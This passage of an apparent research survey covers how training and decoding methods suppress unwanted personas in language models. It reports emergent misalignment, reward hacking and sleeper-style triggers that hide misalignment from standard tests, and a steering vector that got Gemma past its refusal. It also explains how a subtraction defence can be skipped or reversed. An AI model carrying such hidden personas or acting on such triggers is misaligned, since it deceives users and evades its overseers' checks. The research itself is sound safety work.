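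Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this account was incomplete. They repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from tiny shifts in neurons throughout the model. About half of all neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, but the first group had a slightly larger total effect. Setting all the neurons in the first group to their activity after DPO reproduced the whole drop in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B and most of it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

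This correction means the bypass is more diffuse, but it doesn't suggest that DPO deleted anything. In both studies, the value vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This is limited evidence that nothing was deleted, because any short fine-tuning run changes weights very little, as PACE probably does too. The stronger evidence is that a simple change to seven keys restored the behaviour. Both studies concern offensive words in continued text, and a persona such as flattery may depend on the model in a more complicated way.

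Safety-trained chat models also retain persona directions, even for roles they refuse to play. In a test by Gilg and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B declined to play a cruel character. When they kept the same prompt but added a small steering vector to the hidden states at one layer, the model played the character and answered a question about a meaningful life by praising betrayal and screams.

Work on the Assistant axis, published by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues in 2026, gives a similar but broader picture. Li and colleagues describe the axis as a leading direction in the space of personas, which researchers use to study how a model drifts from its default character. On this view, post-training moves the model into an Assistant-like region of that space, and the other regions remain. The persona selection model is a similar account of how models are organised. Neither line of work tested contrastive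 fine-tuning, but both fit the toxicity results and how easily instructions still bring out flattery.

### Whether handling bad text strengthens the persona

Developers have some reason to worry about putting hundreds of cruel or dishonest answers into training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

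*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) explains that emergent misalignment occurs when moving towards a bad persona is the best way to fit the training data. Reinforcement learning can also cause it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes models that became broadly misaligned after OpenAI rewarded them for incorrect answers, and suggests that the training may draw on a representation the model already has. Helpful-only models were affected more than safety-trained ones.

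In the mixture model, suppose a malicious character has a weight of 1% after an ordinary request for code, and that code with a hidden flaw raises this to 60%. SFT on the flawed code raises the character's log odds in proportion to 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. The same character contributes to answers to many kinds of request, so answers about history and medicine change too. If the flawed code is instead the bad output in a pair, training lowers the character's log odds.

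Some contrastive procedures include steps that train the model towards the bad text, such as Ren and Sutherland's SFT on both good and bad outputs and Kim and Lee's SFT on toxic replies. A pair with reversed labels also trains the model towards the negative persona.

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) tested contrastive training alongside fine-tuning that pushes a model toward misalignment. Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of hacked code, which normally produce emergent misalignment. During training, a frozen copy of the model checked the model's answers to other questions against a version of Asimov's laws of robotics. Each answer that failed became the bad output in a pair, with an ethical alternative as the good output, and a DPO term for these pairs was added to the loss with a weight of 0.1. The average alignment score over five runs was 91 with this term and 85 without it. The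 model learned to hack code equally well in both cases.

Using misaligned text as the bad output therefore did no visible harm and seems to have helped. Kolář also tried SFT on good outputs alone, which did not work. The evidence is modest, because the model is small and the judge often gave 85 or 90 to harmless answers that it disagreed with. The hacked code also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the bad outputs. Results from PT-ALIGN and D2O support the same conclusion, since models trained against harmful answers with either method became safer. NPO's effect on Llama's evil persona is a reason for caution, but it appeared only when the prompt asked for evil.

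### Inoculation prompting and hidden triggers

In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on text with an unwanted trait adds an instruction asking for that trait, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training, the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals.

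Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking (gaming a task's test instead of doing the task) and on unpopular tastes in art and music, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in every case. A similar prompt that did not describe the bad behaviour had no such effect. They suggest that the instruction makes the text less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's behaviour everywhere. In the mixture model, the instruction might raise the malicious character's weight to 97% before the answer. The answer then raises it only to 99%, so the push towards the character is 0.02, compared with 0.59 without the instruction.

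Inoculation prompting keeps the instruction during training so that the model ties what it learns to that instruction, whereas contrastive fine-tuning deletes it to change the model's default behavior. After either method, prompts can still bring out the persona. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts still made their inoculated models broadly misaligned, including "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for malice.

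Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a standard test can miss misalignment that certain prompts bring out. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25%. With the same prompt, it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, they trained first on the code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The model could then pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers when a prompt looked like code.

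These experiments show that later training on good outputs can leave a persona hidden until a cue that nobody chose brings it out. They all used SFT, so they don't show that training on pairs would fail in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues add that these remedies often lowered the rate of misalignment even when the cue was present, and so may still be worth using.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even strengthen such a cue. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 4.3% to 6.7%. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one.

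Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the bad data, the task and the prompt always occur together, and training links the behaviour mainly to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the prompt instead. Clean arithmetic problems did not have this effect because they were too different from the bad data.

Mislabelled pairs could have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of 400 flattery pairs have their labels reversed, and all 30 concern health because the model refused to flatter on that subject. The other 370 pairs are similar but don't concern health, so the model could learn to be candid in general and flattering about health. Randomly scattered errors would be less dangerous because they share no cue. In one of the experiments, where the cue was a user's name, removing the name from the data eliminated the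 effect in all nine settings. The analogy is loose, because Clarke and colleagues trained models only to produce text, not to avoid it, and the reward-hacking mixture contained about 194 bad examples rather than 30. It still makes sense to check whether label errors cluster in one subject or one form of instruction.

### Keeping the persona behind a switch

A developer can also keep the negative persona on purpose and tie it to a switch. Gallego's reversed pairs use two system prompts as the switch, and Kim and Lee use a single control token. In the training data, the good output is the preferred one when the switch is off, and the bad output is preferred when it is on. One set of weights then serves as both the assistant and the negative persona model. The developer can turn the switch on to generate new bad outputs for later rounds of training, or to test whether a judge model detects the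 flaw.

The experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that such a switch is easy to build, because its training data has the same contrast that made their cue effective. In their main experiment, 100,000 clean examples raised the rate of the hidden trait from 0% to 72% when the cue was present, while the rate stayed at 0% without it. The separation was less exact in the reward-hacking experiment, where a system prompt that only resembled the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

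A switch is a poor choice for an assistant with public weights, because anyone who has the training data or guesses the marker can turn it on. Later safety training can also miss the behaviour it controls. When Kolář applied his method to a model with a planted "sleeper" behaviour, he found nothing to correct until he activated the trigger, after which the method could train against the behaviour. A contrastive loss can only lower the probability of bad outputs that someone has produced, so a developer who inherits a model with an unknown switch has no pairs to train on. It is safer to keep the switchable model in the laboratory and release a different one.

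### Subtracting the persona while the model writes

Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the model picks each token. The original form compares a strong model with a weaker one. For a persona, the same model can read the text twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the negative prompt. Let p be a token's probability in the first case and q in the second. The token's new score is:

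log p − α log q

A larger α subtracts more of the persona. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model is about to describe the café owner's lease with one of three possible words.

| Next word | After the plain prompt | After the negative prompt | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| risky | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The most likely word changes from "brilliant" to "risky" without any training. But a nonsense word can get the highest score if it is even less likely under the negative prompt than under the plain one. With p at one in 10,000 and q at one in a trillion, it would score far above all three words. A developer can prevent this by considering only tokens that are fairly likely after the plain prompt.

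Hamdan and Yuret's two-model scoring applies a similar method to multiple-choice answers. Lee and colleagues subtracted the persona earlier, in the hidden state. When they removed their toxicity probe's direction from GPT-2's last layer, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, close to DPO's 0.208, with similar fluency. Yang and colleagues adjusted neurons throughout the model as it ran. This could reduce toxicity more than DPO did on all four models, but the text then overlapped less with the reference continuations.

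Subtraction carries no risk of likelihood displacement, and the developer can change α or turn the method off at any time. It roughly doubles the computation for each token, since the model must process two versions of the text. It is also easy to defeat. If the user asks for flattery, both sets of probabilities shift toward it. If both columns of the table held the negative-prompt figures, subtraction would lower "brilliant" from 80% to 59%, and it would still be the most likely word. Anyone running a public copy of the model can skip the subtraction, or reverse its sign and get more flattery than the model would produce without it.
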